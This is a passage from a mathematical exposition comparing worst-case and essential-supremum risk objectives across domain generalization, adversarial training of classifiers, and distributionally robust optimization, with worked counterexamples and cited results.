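What if $Q$ does not have full support? Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, prove a more general equality. They study engineering problems in which a designer picks a decision to minimise the worst cost over an uncertain parameter, and they approximate that worst cost by sampling parameters at random. A sample can only be expected to approach the essential supremum, so they need to know when it equals the ordinary one. Translated to domains, with $S$ for the support of $Q$, their lemma says that for a lower semicontinuous risk

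$$\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{e\sim Q}R^e(f)=\sup_{e\in S}R^e(f).$$

The essential supremum is at most the supremum over the support $S$, even without continuity. The support has probability one, so the supremum over $S$ is a bound that holds with probability one.

For the other direction, again let $M$ be the essential supremum. The set of domains with risk at most $M$ has probability one. It is closed, because lower semicontinuity makes the set of domains with risk above $M$ open. The support $S$ is the smallest closed set with probability one, so it lies inside this set, and the supremum of the risk over $S$ is at most $M$. When $Q$ has full support, $S = \mathcal{E}$, so the essential supremum equals the worst case.

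Lower semicontinuity also rescues the conclusion that Eastwood and colleagues draw about transformed inputs. Suppose the loss is never negative and, for each input, varies continuously with the domain. If domains $e_1,e_2,\dots$ approach $e$, a theorem known as Fatou's lemma gives

$$R^e(f)\ \le\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}R^{e_n}(f).$$

The right-hand side is the limit inferior of the risks as $n$ grows. The risk at $e$ is at most this value, which means the risk is lower semicontinuous. The two objectives therefore agree whenever $Q$ has full support, even if the loss is unbounded and the risk is discontinuous.

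### Holes and spikes

The two values can differ because of $Q$ or because of the risk. In the rotated-digits example with the same smooth risk, if $Q$ is uniform over tilts of at most a right angle to either side, the supremum over all angles is still 0.9. The essential supremum is only 0.5, the risk at a right angle, because larger tilts have probability zero under $Q$. Assif and colleagues call such unexplored regions "holes", and their lemma gives the correct essential supremum because it takes the supremum only over the support of $Q$. A hole makes the two values differ only if the risk is higher somewhere inside it than anywhere outside. If $Q$ covered only the other half of the circle, from one right angle through $\pi$ to the other, both values would be 0.9.

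The risk itself can make the two objectives differ, even when $Q$ is uniform over all angles and its support therefore has no hole. The earlier predictor has risk 0.9 at the angle 1 and 0.1 elsewhere, so its essential supremum is only 0.1. The proof fails here because the set of angles with risk at most 0.1 is the whole circle except one point, which is not closed. The objectives can still differ when many angles have high risk. If the risk is 0.9 at every rational multiple of $\pi$ and 0.1 elsewhere, then every range of angles, however short, contains angles with risk 0.9. But these angles are countable and so form a null set, which leaves the essential supremum at 0.1.

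Lower semicontinuity is sufficient for the two objectives to be equal but not necessary, because they can be equal even when the risk jumps upward. For example, a risk of 0.9 at angles from 1 to 2 inclusive and 0.1 elsewhere is not lower semicontinuous, because the angles with risk above 0.5 form a closed range. But that range has positive probability under a uniform $Q$, so both objectives give 0.9.

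The continuity argument for transformed inputs does not cover a classifier that outputs a label under the 0–1 loss, because the output switches abruptly at the boundary between two labels. The risk of such a classifier could therefore have a spike. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 equally likely images and a classifier mislabels one of them at exactly one angle. Its risk is then 0.001 higher at that angle than at the angles around it. For a spike of 0.8, 800 images would have to fail at the same isolated angle, which seems very unlikely unless someone designs the classifier that way. With a continuous distribution of images, there are no spikes if, at each angle, a rotated image has zero probability of falling exactly on the boundary. Almost every image then keeps its label under a small enough further rotation, so the risk is continuous.

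The two objectives can also have the same optimal value when some predictors have spikes. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains, for each angle, a predictor with a spike there, plus one predictor with risk 0.1 everywhere. The lowest supremum and the lowest essential supremum are both 0.1. This agreement is weaker because it holds only between optimal values. It also arises for classifiers whose individual inputs are perturbed.

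### The uniform distribution is not always enough

Before the corollary about balls, Eastwood and colleagues give a proposition that has a simpler condition but is false as stated. They claim that the two problems are equivalent if the domains form a subset of Euclidean space, $Q$ is uniform on that subset, and the risks are continuous.

Let $\mathcal{E}$ consist of the interval $[0,1]$ and the point 2. The interval might represent the strength of a stain in one laboratory, and the point a scanner elsewhere with no adjustable setting. Let the risk be 0.1 on the interval and 0.9 at 2. This risk is continuous, even at 2, because 2 is an isolated point of $\mathcal{E}$. A point has no length, so the uniform distribution on $\mathcal{E}$ gives 2 probability zero. The supremum is therefore 0.9, but the essential supremum is 0.1.

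The error in the proof is the assumption that a ball around $e_0$ in $\mathcal{E}$ has positive probability. Here $e_0=2$, and the ball of radius $\tfrac12$ around it in $\mathcal{E}$ contains only the point 2, which has probability zero. The corollary avoids the problem because it requires every ball to have positive probability. If $Q$ gave the point 2 a probability of 0.001 and spread the rest over the interval, both objectives would be 0.9.

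The two objectives can differ even when $\mathcal{E}$ has no isolated points. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a square with a thin line segment attached to one side, and let the risk be 0.1 on the square and rise steadily to 0.9 at the far end of the segment. The set is connected and the risk is continuous, but the segment has no area and therefore probability zero. The essential supremum is again 0.1, while the worst-case risk is 0.9. One way to repair the proposition is to require that every domain be the center of a small Euclidean ball contained in $\mathcal{E}$, or a limit of such centers. Intervals, discs, boxes and the set of rotation angles all meet this requirement, so the proposition is correct for its intended examples.

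They then extend the result to any $Q$ that puts positive probability on "any closed subset" of $\mathcal{E}$, and give a truncated Gaussian as an example. Taken literally, this condition is impossible to meet on an interval, because a single point is a closed set and so every domain would need positive probability. Both the uniform distribution and the truncated Gaussian would fail it. They presumably intended the condition on balls in the corollary.

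Another condition they offer is that the uniform distribution be absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$. For continuous risks, this works when the uniform distribution has full support, since $Q$ then does too, but it is stronger than necessary. The distribution that puts positive weight on every rational number in $[0,1]$ violates the condition, yet it has full support and so gives equality for every continuous risk. The condition also does not rule out the counterexample, where $Q$ is the uniform distribution and satisfies it trivially.

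### The distance between domains is a choice

The two objectives are equal if there is a distance between domains under which the risks are continuous and $Q$ has full support. The distance matters only for these conditions, since neither the supremum nor the essential supremum depends on it. A distance that separates domains more sharply makes continuity easier to satisfy but full support harder.

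If every two distinct domains are at distance 1, every risk is continuous, because no domain has close neighbours. A ball of radius $\tfrac12$ contains a single domain, so full support means that every domain has positive probability. The result for domains on a list is therefore a special case of the result for continuous risks.

For hospitals, a useful distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two data distributions give to any one event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the risks of any predictor in two hospitals differ by at most this distance. Risk is therefore continuous, even under the 0–1 loss, and the only remaining condition is that $Q$ gives positive probability to the hospitals close to any given one. Total variation works poorly for rotated digits. If the data are a finite set of images and no two rotated copies coincide, any two angles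 produce entirely different images and are at distance 1. Each angle is then isolated, so the uniform distribution does not have full support. Measuring distance by the angle itself avoids this problem.

### Is the essential supremum less conservative?

When the equality conditions hold, the essential supremum can exclude domains and still be "no less conservative" than the worst case, as Eastwood and colleagues put it. In the rotated digits example with uniform $Q$, the essential supremum does not depend on the angle $\pi$ or any other single angle. But removing $\pi$ from the worst-case problem would also leave the supremum at 0.9, because the neighbouring angles are almost as bad.

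Their example of a neglected domain is different because $Q$ is discrete. A domain of probability zero on a list has no neighbours to stand in for it, so the claim can fail, as it does for domain C in the three-domain example. Their equality result for discrete sets excludes this case by requiring positive probability everywhere.

These conditions are natural for rotation angles, brightness or noise levels, where small changes usually have small effects and a modeller can easily spread $Q$ over the whole range. They are much more demanding for hospitals. If $Q$ describes the large centres that share data, and rural hospitals have data distributions unlike any of theirs, then the rural hospitals lie outside the support of $Q$. Continuity of the risk then does not ensure that the essential supremum accounts for their risk, because no hospital with positive probability is close enough to them.

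When the conditions hold, replacing the maximum with the essential supremum cannot make training less cautious. Eastwood and colleagues give this as their reason for also ignoring improbable domains.

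## Perturbations of a single input

The choice between a supremum and an essential supremum also arises within a single domain, when someone can alter each input slightly before the classifier labels it. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives the example of a dog photograph that a network labels as a hand-blower after a slight change. Adversarial training guards against such changes by minimising the loss on the worst altered version of each training input.

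Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs and labels, and let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the open ball around $x$, meaning all inputs at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from it. The objective is

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\tilde x\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f(\tilde x),y)\Big].$$

Under the 0–1 loss, the supremum is 1 if the classifier gives any input in the ball a label other than $y$, and 0 otherwise. With two labels, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, split the resulting risk into the ordinary error rate and the probability of drawing an input that the classifier labels correctly but that lies within $\varepsilon$ of one that it labels differently.

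### The essential version needs a reference measure

The essential version replaces the inner supremum:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\nu\text{-}\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\tilde x\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell(f(\tilde x),y)\Big].$$

Here $\nu$ is a reference measure on inputs that determines which mistakes the objective ignores. Under the 0–1 loss, the inner term is 1 only if the mislabelled inputs in the ball have positive measure under $\nu$.

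The data distribution $P$ determines the outer average but not $\nu$. The measure $\nu$ could be the distribution of the inputs, ordinary volume, or a separate distribution for each input. Robey and colleagues choose the last, with the uniform distribution on the set of allowed perturbations as their main example.

Volume is not always a usable reference measure. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) studies attacks with a small Hamming distance, which change only a few coordinates of the input, by any amount. The images that differ from a given one in at most three pixels have zero volume in the space of all images, just as a line has zero area in a plane. An essential supremum under volume would therefore ignore every such attack. A usable reference measure would have to be concentrated on the altered images, such as the distribution obtained by picking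 three pixels at random and then drawing their new values.

### Two data points on a line

Bungert and colleagues use an example on the real line to show how much the reference measure matters. The input is either $-1$ (with label 0) or $1$ (with label 1), each with probability one half, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is between 1 and 2.

When $\varepsilon=1.5$, the balls around $-1$ and $1$ are the intervals $(-2.5,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,2.5)$, which both contain the point 0. A classifier that gives this point the label 1 makes a mistake in the ball around $-1$, and one that gives it the label 0 makes a mistake in the ball around $1$. Every classifier therefore has a worst-case risk of at least $\tfrac12$. A classifier that always answers 0 achieves this, so the best worst-case risk is $\tfrac12$.

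Now let $\nu$ be the distribution of the inputs. In the balls around $-1$ and $1$, only the center has positive probability, so the essential supremum at each data point is the loss at that point. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 anywhere between the two points has an essential risk of 0. The radius does not affect this risk, because under this measure an adversary cannot move an input off the data points.

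If $\nu$ is length instead, the best essential risk is again $\tfrac12$. The two balls overlap on $(-0.5,0.5)$, which has length 1. Any classifier either assigns label 1 to a set of positive length in the overlap, which counts as a mistake for the data point $-1$, or assigns label 0 to almost all of the overlap, which counts as a mistake for the data point $1$.

The distribution of a finite training sample puts all its weight on the training inputs, so using it as $\nu$ removes nearly all the protection that adversarial training is meant to give.

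### One mislabelled point can separate the two risks

Even when the essential supremum is taken with respect to volume, a fixed classifier's worst-case risk can exceed its essential risk. Suppose inputs are uniform on the intervals $[-2,-1]$ and $[1,2]$, with label 0 on the negative interval and 1 on the positive one, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. A classifier labels every number by its sign, except 1.5, which it labels 0. Its ordinary error rate and its essential risk with respect to length are both 0. But an adversary can move any input between 1.4 and 1.6 to 1.5. Those inputs have probability $0.2/2=0.1$, so the worst-case risk is 10%.

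The mislabelled point can also be a data point. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) place two data points with opposite labels in the plane, far enough apart that the balls around them don't overlap. Their classifier labels each side of the dividing line correctly, except that it mislabels one of the data points. Under uniform perturbations, the essential risk is 0 because a single point of the ball has probability zero, even though the classifier is wrong on half the unperturbed data.

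One remedy is to penalise the larger of the loss at the unaltered input and the essential supremum of the loss over its ball. In the plane example this gives $\tfrac12$, the same as the worst-case risk. The remedy doesn't close the gap in general, since the classifier that fails only at 1.5 still scores 0 because the data distribution gives that input probability zero.

### Repairing a classifier on a null set

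These examples concern fixed classifiers. The lowest risk any classifier can achieve may still be the same under both objectives, because relabeling a null set of inputs can remove the isolated mistakes. Bungert and colleagues prove this for two labels and the 0–1 loss.

Their reference measure $\nu$ must satisfy three conditions. The distribution of the inputs must be absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$. Every input at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from the support of the data must lie in the support of $\nu$. The measure $\nu$ must also be locally doubling, which means that at almost every point, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies its measure by a bounded factor. In Euclidean space, they suggest adding a Gaussian distribution to the distribution of the inputs. The Gaussian gives every open set positive measure, and the input distribution ensures that $\nu$ gives positive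 measure to each data point that has positive probability. In the example with points at $-1$ and $1$, the data distribution alone fails the second condition because 0 is at distance less than $\varepsilon$ from both points but outside the support.

The construction starts from any classifier $f$. Let $D_1$ be the set of points in the support of the data around which $f$ labels the whole ball 1, except on a $\nu$-null set, and let $D_0$ be the corresponding set for label 0. The new classifier assigns 1 to every input within $\varepsilon$ of $D_1$ and 0 to every input within $\varepsilon$ of $D_0$, and it agrees with $f$ everywhere else.

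The two instructions never conflict. If an input were within $\varepsilon$ of both sets, a small ball around it would lie inside one ball labelled 1 almost everywhere and another labelled 0 almost everywhere. This is impossible because the input is in the support of $\nu$, so the small ball has positive measure.

The relabelling also changes only a null set. The region near $D_1$ is a union of balls, and in each of them the inputs that change label form a null set. There may be uncountably many balls, but in Euclidean space countably many of them already cover the region, and a countable union of null sets is null. (Bungert and colleagues use the doubling condition for this step.)

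After the repair, the ball around each data point either has a single label throughout or contains both labels on sets of positive measure. In both cases the supremum equals the essential supremum. Since changing the classifier on a null set does not change its essential risk, the repaired classifier's worst-case risk equals the original classifier's essential risk. The best worst-case risk is therefore no larger than the best essential risk. It is also no smaller, because a supremum is never below the essential supremum. The two are therefore equal.

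In the interval example, the repair changes the label of 1.5 from 0 to 1, and the worst-case risk falls from 10% to 0.

### A separate distribution for each input

When each input $x$ has its own distribution $m_x$ of perturbations, the same argument needs one more condition. *It Begins with a Boundary* assumes that $m_x$ puts all its probability inside the ball around $x$ and that its support contains the whole ball. It also assumes that where the balls of two data points overlap, any set that is null for one point's distribution is null for the other's. Uniform distributions on balls in Euclidean space meet all of this, and the best essential and worst-case risks are then equal over all Borel classifiers. (Borel sets are those that one can build from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements, and a Borel classifier gives each label to a Borel set.)

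The agreement on null sets is necessary. For the earlier data points $-1$ and $1$ with $\varepsilon=1.5$, suppose the perturbed values of $-1$ are uniform on its ball, while those of $1$ are always rational and take every rational value in its ball with positive probability. Both distributions have full support on their balls. A classifier that gives the label 1 to rational numbers above $-0.5$ and the label 0 to everything else is correct with probability one around both data points, so its essential risk is 0. The best worst-case risk is still $\tfrac12$.

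Equal optimal values also don't guarantee that a classifier with the best essential risk is close to one with the best worst-case risk. *It Begins with a Boundary* has an example with three data points, which we can place at 0, 1 and 3 with $\varepsilon=1.5$. The points 0 and 1 have label 0 and probabilities $\tfrac25$ and $\tfrac15$. The point 3 has label 1 and probability $\tfrac25$. The balls around 1 and 3 overlap, so no classifier can be correct on both. The risk is lowest when only the ball around 1 contains errors, which gives a best risk of $\tfrac15$ under either objective.

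Consider the classifier that gives the label 1 to the interval $(1.5,4.5)$ and to the single point 1. Its essential risk under uniform perturbations is $\tfrac15$, the best possible. But the point 1 lies in the ball around 0, so an adversary can also defeat the classifier there, and the worst-case risk is $\tfrac15+\tfrac25=\tfrac35$. Relabelling the point 1 would fix this, but the change would not be negligible, since a fifth of the data sits at that point. The paper instead lets each $m_x$ mix uniform perturbations with nearby data points in equal parts. A perturbation of 0 then lands on 1 with positive probability, so the essential risk also rises to $\tfrac35$.

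### Restricted model classes

The repair produces a new classifier, which must also belong to $\mathcal F$ for the best values to be equal. It does when $\mathcal F$ is the set of all Borel classifiers, but it may not when $\mathcal F$ is a particular family of models, which is why Robey and colleagues say only that the two values can agree "for rich enough hypothesis classes".

For example, suppose a system combines a trained model with a fixed table of answers for specific inputs. In the interval example, let the table contain the wrong answer 0 for the input 1.5. Training can adjust the model but not the table, so every classifier in $\mathcal F$ has a worst-case risk of at least 10%, while the best essential risk can be 0.

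### Measurability and the existence of a best classifier

Mathematicians also use the essential-supremum version to study the worst-case problem, for reasons largely unrelated to which mistakes matter.

The worst-case risk is an average over the data, so it is defined only if the set of inputs from which an adversary can reach a mistake is measurable. With open balls, this set is always measurable because it is a union of open balls and therefore open. Measurability is harder to establish with closed balls, which also include the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) cites a result by Pydi and Jog that in two or more dimensions, for every radius, there is a Borel set whose expansion by closed balls of that radius is not a Borel set.

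Awasthi and colleagues solve this measurability problem by working with universally measurable sets, a larger collection to which every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends. They prove that expanding such a set by closed balls gives a set that is also universally measurable. Their paper corrects an earlier version that contained an error about measurability in general metric spaces. The essential version avoids the problem for both kinds of ball. It depends only on whether the mislabelled part of the ball has positive $\nu$-measure, and for a Borel classifier that measure is a measurable function of the centre.

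Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, write that closed balls are the usual choice and do not change the model drastically. But they can change the optimal value at particular radii. With data at $-1$ and $1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the open balls don't overlap, so the best worst-case risk is 0. The closed balls share the point 0, so the best worst-case risk is $\tfrac12$. The best essential risk with respect to length is 0 in both cases, so the worst-case and essential optimal values differ for closed balls at this radius. *It Begins with a Boundary* cites a proof that the open-ball and closed-ball problems have the same optimal value for all but countably many $\varepsilon$.

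The other reason concerns whether a minimiser exists, meaning a classifier that attains the lowest possible risk. For the ordinary error rate, one can construct a minimiser by choosing the more probable label at each input. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this construction fails for the worst-case risk, because the loss at an input depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the ball around it.

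A standard alternative is to take a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the best value and look for a limit. The relevant kind of limit determines a classifier only up to a null set, but changing the label at a single point can change the worst-case risk. Changes on a null set do not affect the essential risk, so Bungert and colleagues minimise it first. Their limit may be a function with values between 0 and 1 rather than a classifier, for example if the labels in the sequence alternate on a finer and finer scale. They show that the limit's risk is no higher than the limit of the risks, and that thresholding the function at almost any level gives an optimal classifier. Modifying that classifier on a null set then gives a minimiser of the worst-case risk. This proves that a minimiser exists for open balls, a case Awasthi and colleagues had left unresolved when they proved existence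 for closed balls in Euclidean space.

Awasthi and colleagues have a related repair that needs no reference measure. It changes an input's label from 1 to 0 if every closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ containing the input also contains an input with label 0. This cannot raise the worst-case risk. If an adversary can move a data point to one of the changed inputs, the ball around that point already contained an input with label 0, so the change creates no new mistakes for data with label 1, and it may remove mistakes for data with label 0. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes such repairs as shrinking and expanding a region by $\varepsilon$ in succession.

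### Ordinary networks make mistakes on sets of positive volume

A typical neural network computes a score that varies continuously with the input and derives the label from that score. Suppose the label is 1 when the score is above zero, and consider a data point $x$ whose true label is 0. The mislabelled inputs are those $x'$ with $s(x')>0$, where $s$ is the score. This set is open because $s$ is continuous. As with continuous risks over domains, one mislabelled input in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$ implies a mislabelled region of positive volume there. So under uniform perturbations, the essential supremum is 1 whenever the supremum is.

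For a data point with true label 1, the mislabelled inputs are those with $s(x)\le0$, which may not form an open set. If the score is zero at one point and positive everywhere else, the classifier makes a mistake only at that point. The two risks could then differ, but this requires the score to reach exactly zero without crossing it. If the loss is continuous in the input, as training losses usually are, ties at $s(x)=0$ make no difference.

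The mislabelled inputs in the perturbation ball have positive volume, but it can be extremely small. If the score exceeds zero by $c$ at a mislabelled input and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then every input within a distance $r=c/L$ is also mislabelled. When the ball of radius $r$ around that input lies inside the perturbation ball, it fills a share $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ of the volume, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d=784$, so a radius of $r=\varepsilon/10$ guarantees a share of at least $10^{-784}$, though the true share may be much larger.

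The same conclusion holds for digital images without assuming continuity. If each of the 784 pixels can change by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, an image has at most $17^{784}$ altered versions. Each version has positive probability under the uniform distribution, so the essential supremum equals the maximum. Null sets therefore have almost no effect for ordinary image classifiers. A less strict training objective would have to allow mistakes on a positive fraction of perturbations.

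### Adversarial examples and the rational numbers

Early work on adversarial examples suggested that they form something close to a null set. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that does well on test images could fail on images almost identical to them. They offered as a possible explanation that the failures have extremely low probability but are dense, "much like the rational numbers", meaning that every neighbourhood, however small, contains one. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often the failures occur.

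Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the analogy into a classifier of positive and negative numbers that is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. A number drawn at random from a continuous distribution is irrational with probability one, so the classifier makes no mistakes on test data. Yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the worst-case risk is 1 for any $\varepsilon>0$. If the data stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from zero, the essential risk with respect to length is 0.

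Tanay and Griffin then ask why a deep network would learn such a strange rule. A network with a continuous score cannot follow it exactly. If the score is strictly positive at an input, it stays positive in some small ball around that input, so no mistakes of this kind occur arbitrarily close to it. The original remark was about low probability, not zero probability, so it is still compatible with many small regions of positive volume.

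Later explanations of adversarial examples did not assume a dense set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed these examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $a$, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon an$, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. In this account the mislabelled inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region of infinite volume.

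Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with $n$, so the relative change stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on 28-by-28-pixel images and then on versions enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7% both times. The perturbation needed to make the classifier fail on 99% of digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image width, and looked equally strong at both sizes. This is good evidence that more pixels alone don't make a classifier more vulnerable, though it covers only one linear task. They argue instead that real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that a boundary can separate the classes on that surface yet be tilted so that it lies close to the surface everywhere.

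In their picture, random noise rarely reveals the problem because a random perturbation in high dimensions is unlikely to point towards the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance $\varepsilon/2$ from an image, half the permitted change. The share of the perturbation ball beyond the boundary is about 20% for an image with two pixels, but about $3\times10^{-51}$ for one with 784. The supremum and the essential supremum of the 0–1 loss are both 1 in either case, but with 784 pixels no feasible number of random perturbations would find a mistake.

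## Sets of distributions that can or cannot reach new domains

Adversarial training guards against changes to single inputs. Distributionally robust optimization guards against changes to the whole distribution from which data, or domains, come. Its ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ usually surrounds a reference distribution $P$, often an estimate from past data, and the aim is to minimise the largest expected loss over that set:

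$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sup_{P'\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P'}\big[L_f(z)\big].$$

Here $L_f(z)$ is the loss of $f$ in scenario $z$. A scenario can be a single labelled photograph or a whole domain. If $z$ is a domain, $L_f(z)$ is the risk of $f$ in that domain, and $P$ is the distribution over domains that earlier sections called $Q$.

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the field to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf. Scarf asked how many papers a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 20 and the vendor orders 100 papers. The largest possible expected shortage is 10 papers, compared with about 8 under a normal distribution, and it occurs when demand is 80 or 120 with equal probability. Scarf's ambiguity set contains this two-point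 distribution whether or not demand has ever been 80 or 120. Many later sets contain only distributions that give zero probability to every event that has zero probability under $P$.

### The two extremes

Fix a predictor and write $L(z)$ for its loss, which we take to be bounded. Suppose first that $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over the scenarios. No expected loss can exceed the supremum of $L$. For any $\varepsilon>0$, some scenario has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, and the distribution that puts all its probability on that scenario has the same expected loss. So

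$$\sup_{\text{all }P'}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L]=\sup_z L(z),$$

and the worst-case objective is distributionally robust optimization with the largest possible ambiguity set.

Now suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Let $M$ be the essential supremum of $L$ under $P$. The loss exceeds $M$ only on a null set of $P$, which is also a null set of every $P'$ in $\mathcal{U}$, so no expected loss is above $M$. To get close to $M$, take any $t<M$. The scenarios with loss above $t$ have positive probability under $P$, so we can condition $P$ on them. The conditional distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and its expected loss is above $t$. Since $t$ can be as close to $M$ as we like,

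$$\sup_{P'\ll P}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L]=\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{z\sim P}L(z).$$

For predictor $f$ in the three-domain example, the worst case over the first set is 0.9, reached with all the weight on C. The worst case over the second set is 0.3, reached with all the weight on B.

When $P$ is continuous, the second supremum may be a limit that no alternative attains. In the rotated digits example, let $P$ be uniform and let the risk peak at 0.9 for upside-down digits. Conditioning $P$ on ever narrower ranges around $\pi$ brings the expected risk arbitrarily close to 0.9. The expected risk never equals 0.9, because every absolutely continuous alternative gives the angle $\pi$ probability zero.

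### The price of a new scenario

Both of these sets contain distributions that are nothing like $P$. Most sets used in practice contain only distributions within a chosen radius of $P$, and the distance measure determines whether those distributions can include new scenarios.

A large family of such measures, the $\phi$-divergences, compares the two probabilities of each scenario. For a finite list of scenarios with probabilities $p_i$ under $P$ and $p'_i$ under $P'$,

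$$D_\phi(P'\|P)=\sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p'_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function that is never negative and equals zero at 1. If $p_i=0$ but $p'_i>0$, the ratio is undefined, and the definition takes a limit instead. Write $t$ for the ratio $p'_i/p_i$. The term for scenario $i$ is then

$$p_i\,\phi(t)=p'_i\,\frac{\phi(t)}{t},$$

and $t$ goes to infinity as $p_i$ falls to zero. So giving weight $w$ to a zero-probability scenario adds $w\lim_{t\to\infty}\phi(t)/t$ to the divergence. If this limit is infinite, no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that gives the scenario any weight, and every member of the ball is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. If the limit is finite, every ball of positive radius contains distributions that reach the new scenario.

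Kuhn and colleagues state the same growth condition for general distributions and credit Bayraksan and Love (2015) with classifying the divergences for finitely many scenarios. Similarly, removing scenario $i$ is possible only if $\phi(0)$ is finite, because taking away all its weight adds $p_i\phi(0)$ to the divergence.

| Divergence | $\phi(t)$ | $\lim\phi(t)/t$ | New scenarios can enter | $\phi(0)$ | Old scenarios can vanish |
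|---|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | $t\log t-t+1$ | $\infty$ | no | 1 | yes |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(t-1)^2$ | $\infty$ | no | 1 | yes |
| Likelihood | $-\log t+t-1$ | 1 | yes | $\infty$ | no |
| Neyman $\chi^2$ | $(t-1)^2/t$ | 1 | yes | $\infty$ | no |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12$ | yes | $\tfrac12$ | yes |

The likelihood divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its two arguments swapped, and the swap reverses both answers. In the three-domain example, moving 10% of A's weight and 10% of B's weight to C gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.27 and 0.1. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)$ is infinite, but $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P')$ is only $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$. Whether a paper's "KL ball" guards against new domains therefore depends on the order of the arguments.

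Authors can also rule out new scenarios directly. According to Kuhn and colleagues, much of the literature uses restricted sets, which require absolute continuity even when the divergence does not. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, include this requirement in their objective, although the growth condition would impose it anyway because they use the Cressie–Read family, in which $\phi$ grows like $t^k$ with $k>1$. For $k=2$ and radius $\rho$, they show that the largest expected loss is at most the mean loss under $P$ plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times its standard deviation. For predictor $f$ this bound is $0.16+0.092\sqrt{2\rho}$, and it would be the same if the risk of $f$ on C were 0.2 instead of 0.9.

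### Kullback–Leibler balls

The Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $r$ contains every $P'$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P'}\Big[\log\frac{p'(z)}{p(z)}\Big]\le r.$$

In the three-domain example, every distribution in the ball gives C probability zero, so its weight $b$ on B determines it. The expected risk of $f$ is $0.1+0.2b$. Increasing $b$ from 0.3 to 0.4 requires a radius of about 0.023 and raises the expected risk from 0.16 to 0.18. At radius $\log(1/0.3)\approx1.20$, the ball contains the distribution with all its weight on B, and the largest expected risk is 0.3, where it stays for any larger radius. Therefore, no radius makes training on this example as conservative as the worst-case objective.

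For a bounded loss, the largest expected loss over the ball has a formula that involves only $P$:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L]=\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\frac rt+\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{tL}\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is a penalty that shrinks as $t$ grows. The second is the log-exponential average from the comparison of average and worst-case objectives. As the radius $r$ grows, the best choice of $t$ increases and the value approaches the essential supremum.

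At a fixed radius, though, the objective does not jump when C goes from probability zero to a very small probability. With $r=1$, the largest expected risk of $f$ is 0.292 if C has probability zero and 0.353 if C has probability 0.001. In the second case, it reaches 0.9 only at $r=\log1000\approx6.9$, the divergence of the distribution that puts all its weight on C. The radius needed to make a rare domain common is large under this divergence, and it grows without limit as the domain gets rarer.

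### Moving mass under total variation

For total variation we can find the worst alternative by hand. If $P'$ is within total variation distance $\delta$ of $P$, it arises from $P$ by removing at most $\delta$ of probability and placing it elsewhere. To raise the expected loss as much as possible, remove mass $\delta$ from the scenarios with the lowest losses and place it on the scenario with the highest. The remaining mass is the worst $1-\delta$ share of $P$, and its average loss is the conditional value at risk at that share, written $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\delta}$. This gives

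$$\sup_{\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[L]=\delta\,\sup_z L(z)+(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\delta}(L).$$

No other distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss. Any $P'$ in the ball shares a mass of at least $1-\delta$ with $P$. A portion of this shared mass of size $1-\delta$ contributes at most as much loss as the worst $1-\delta$ of $P$, and the loss on the remaining mass $\delta$ is at most the supremum.

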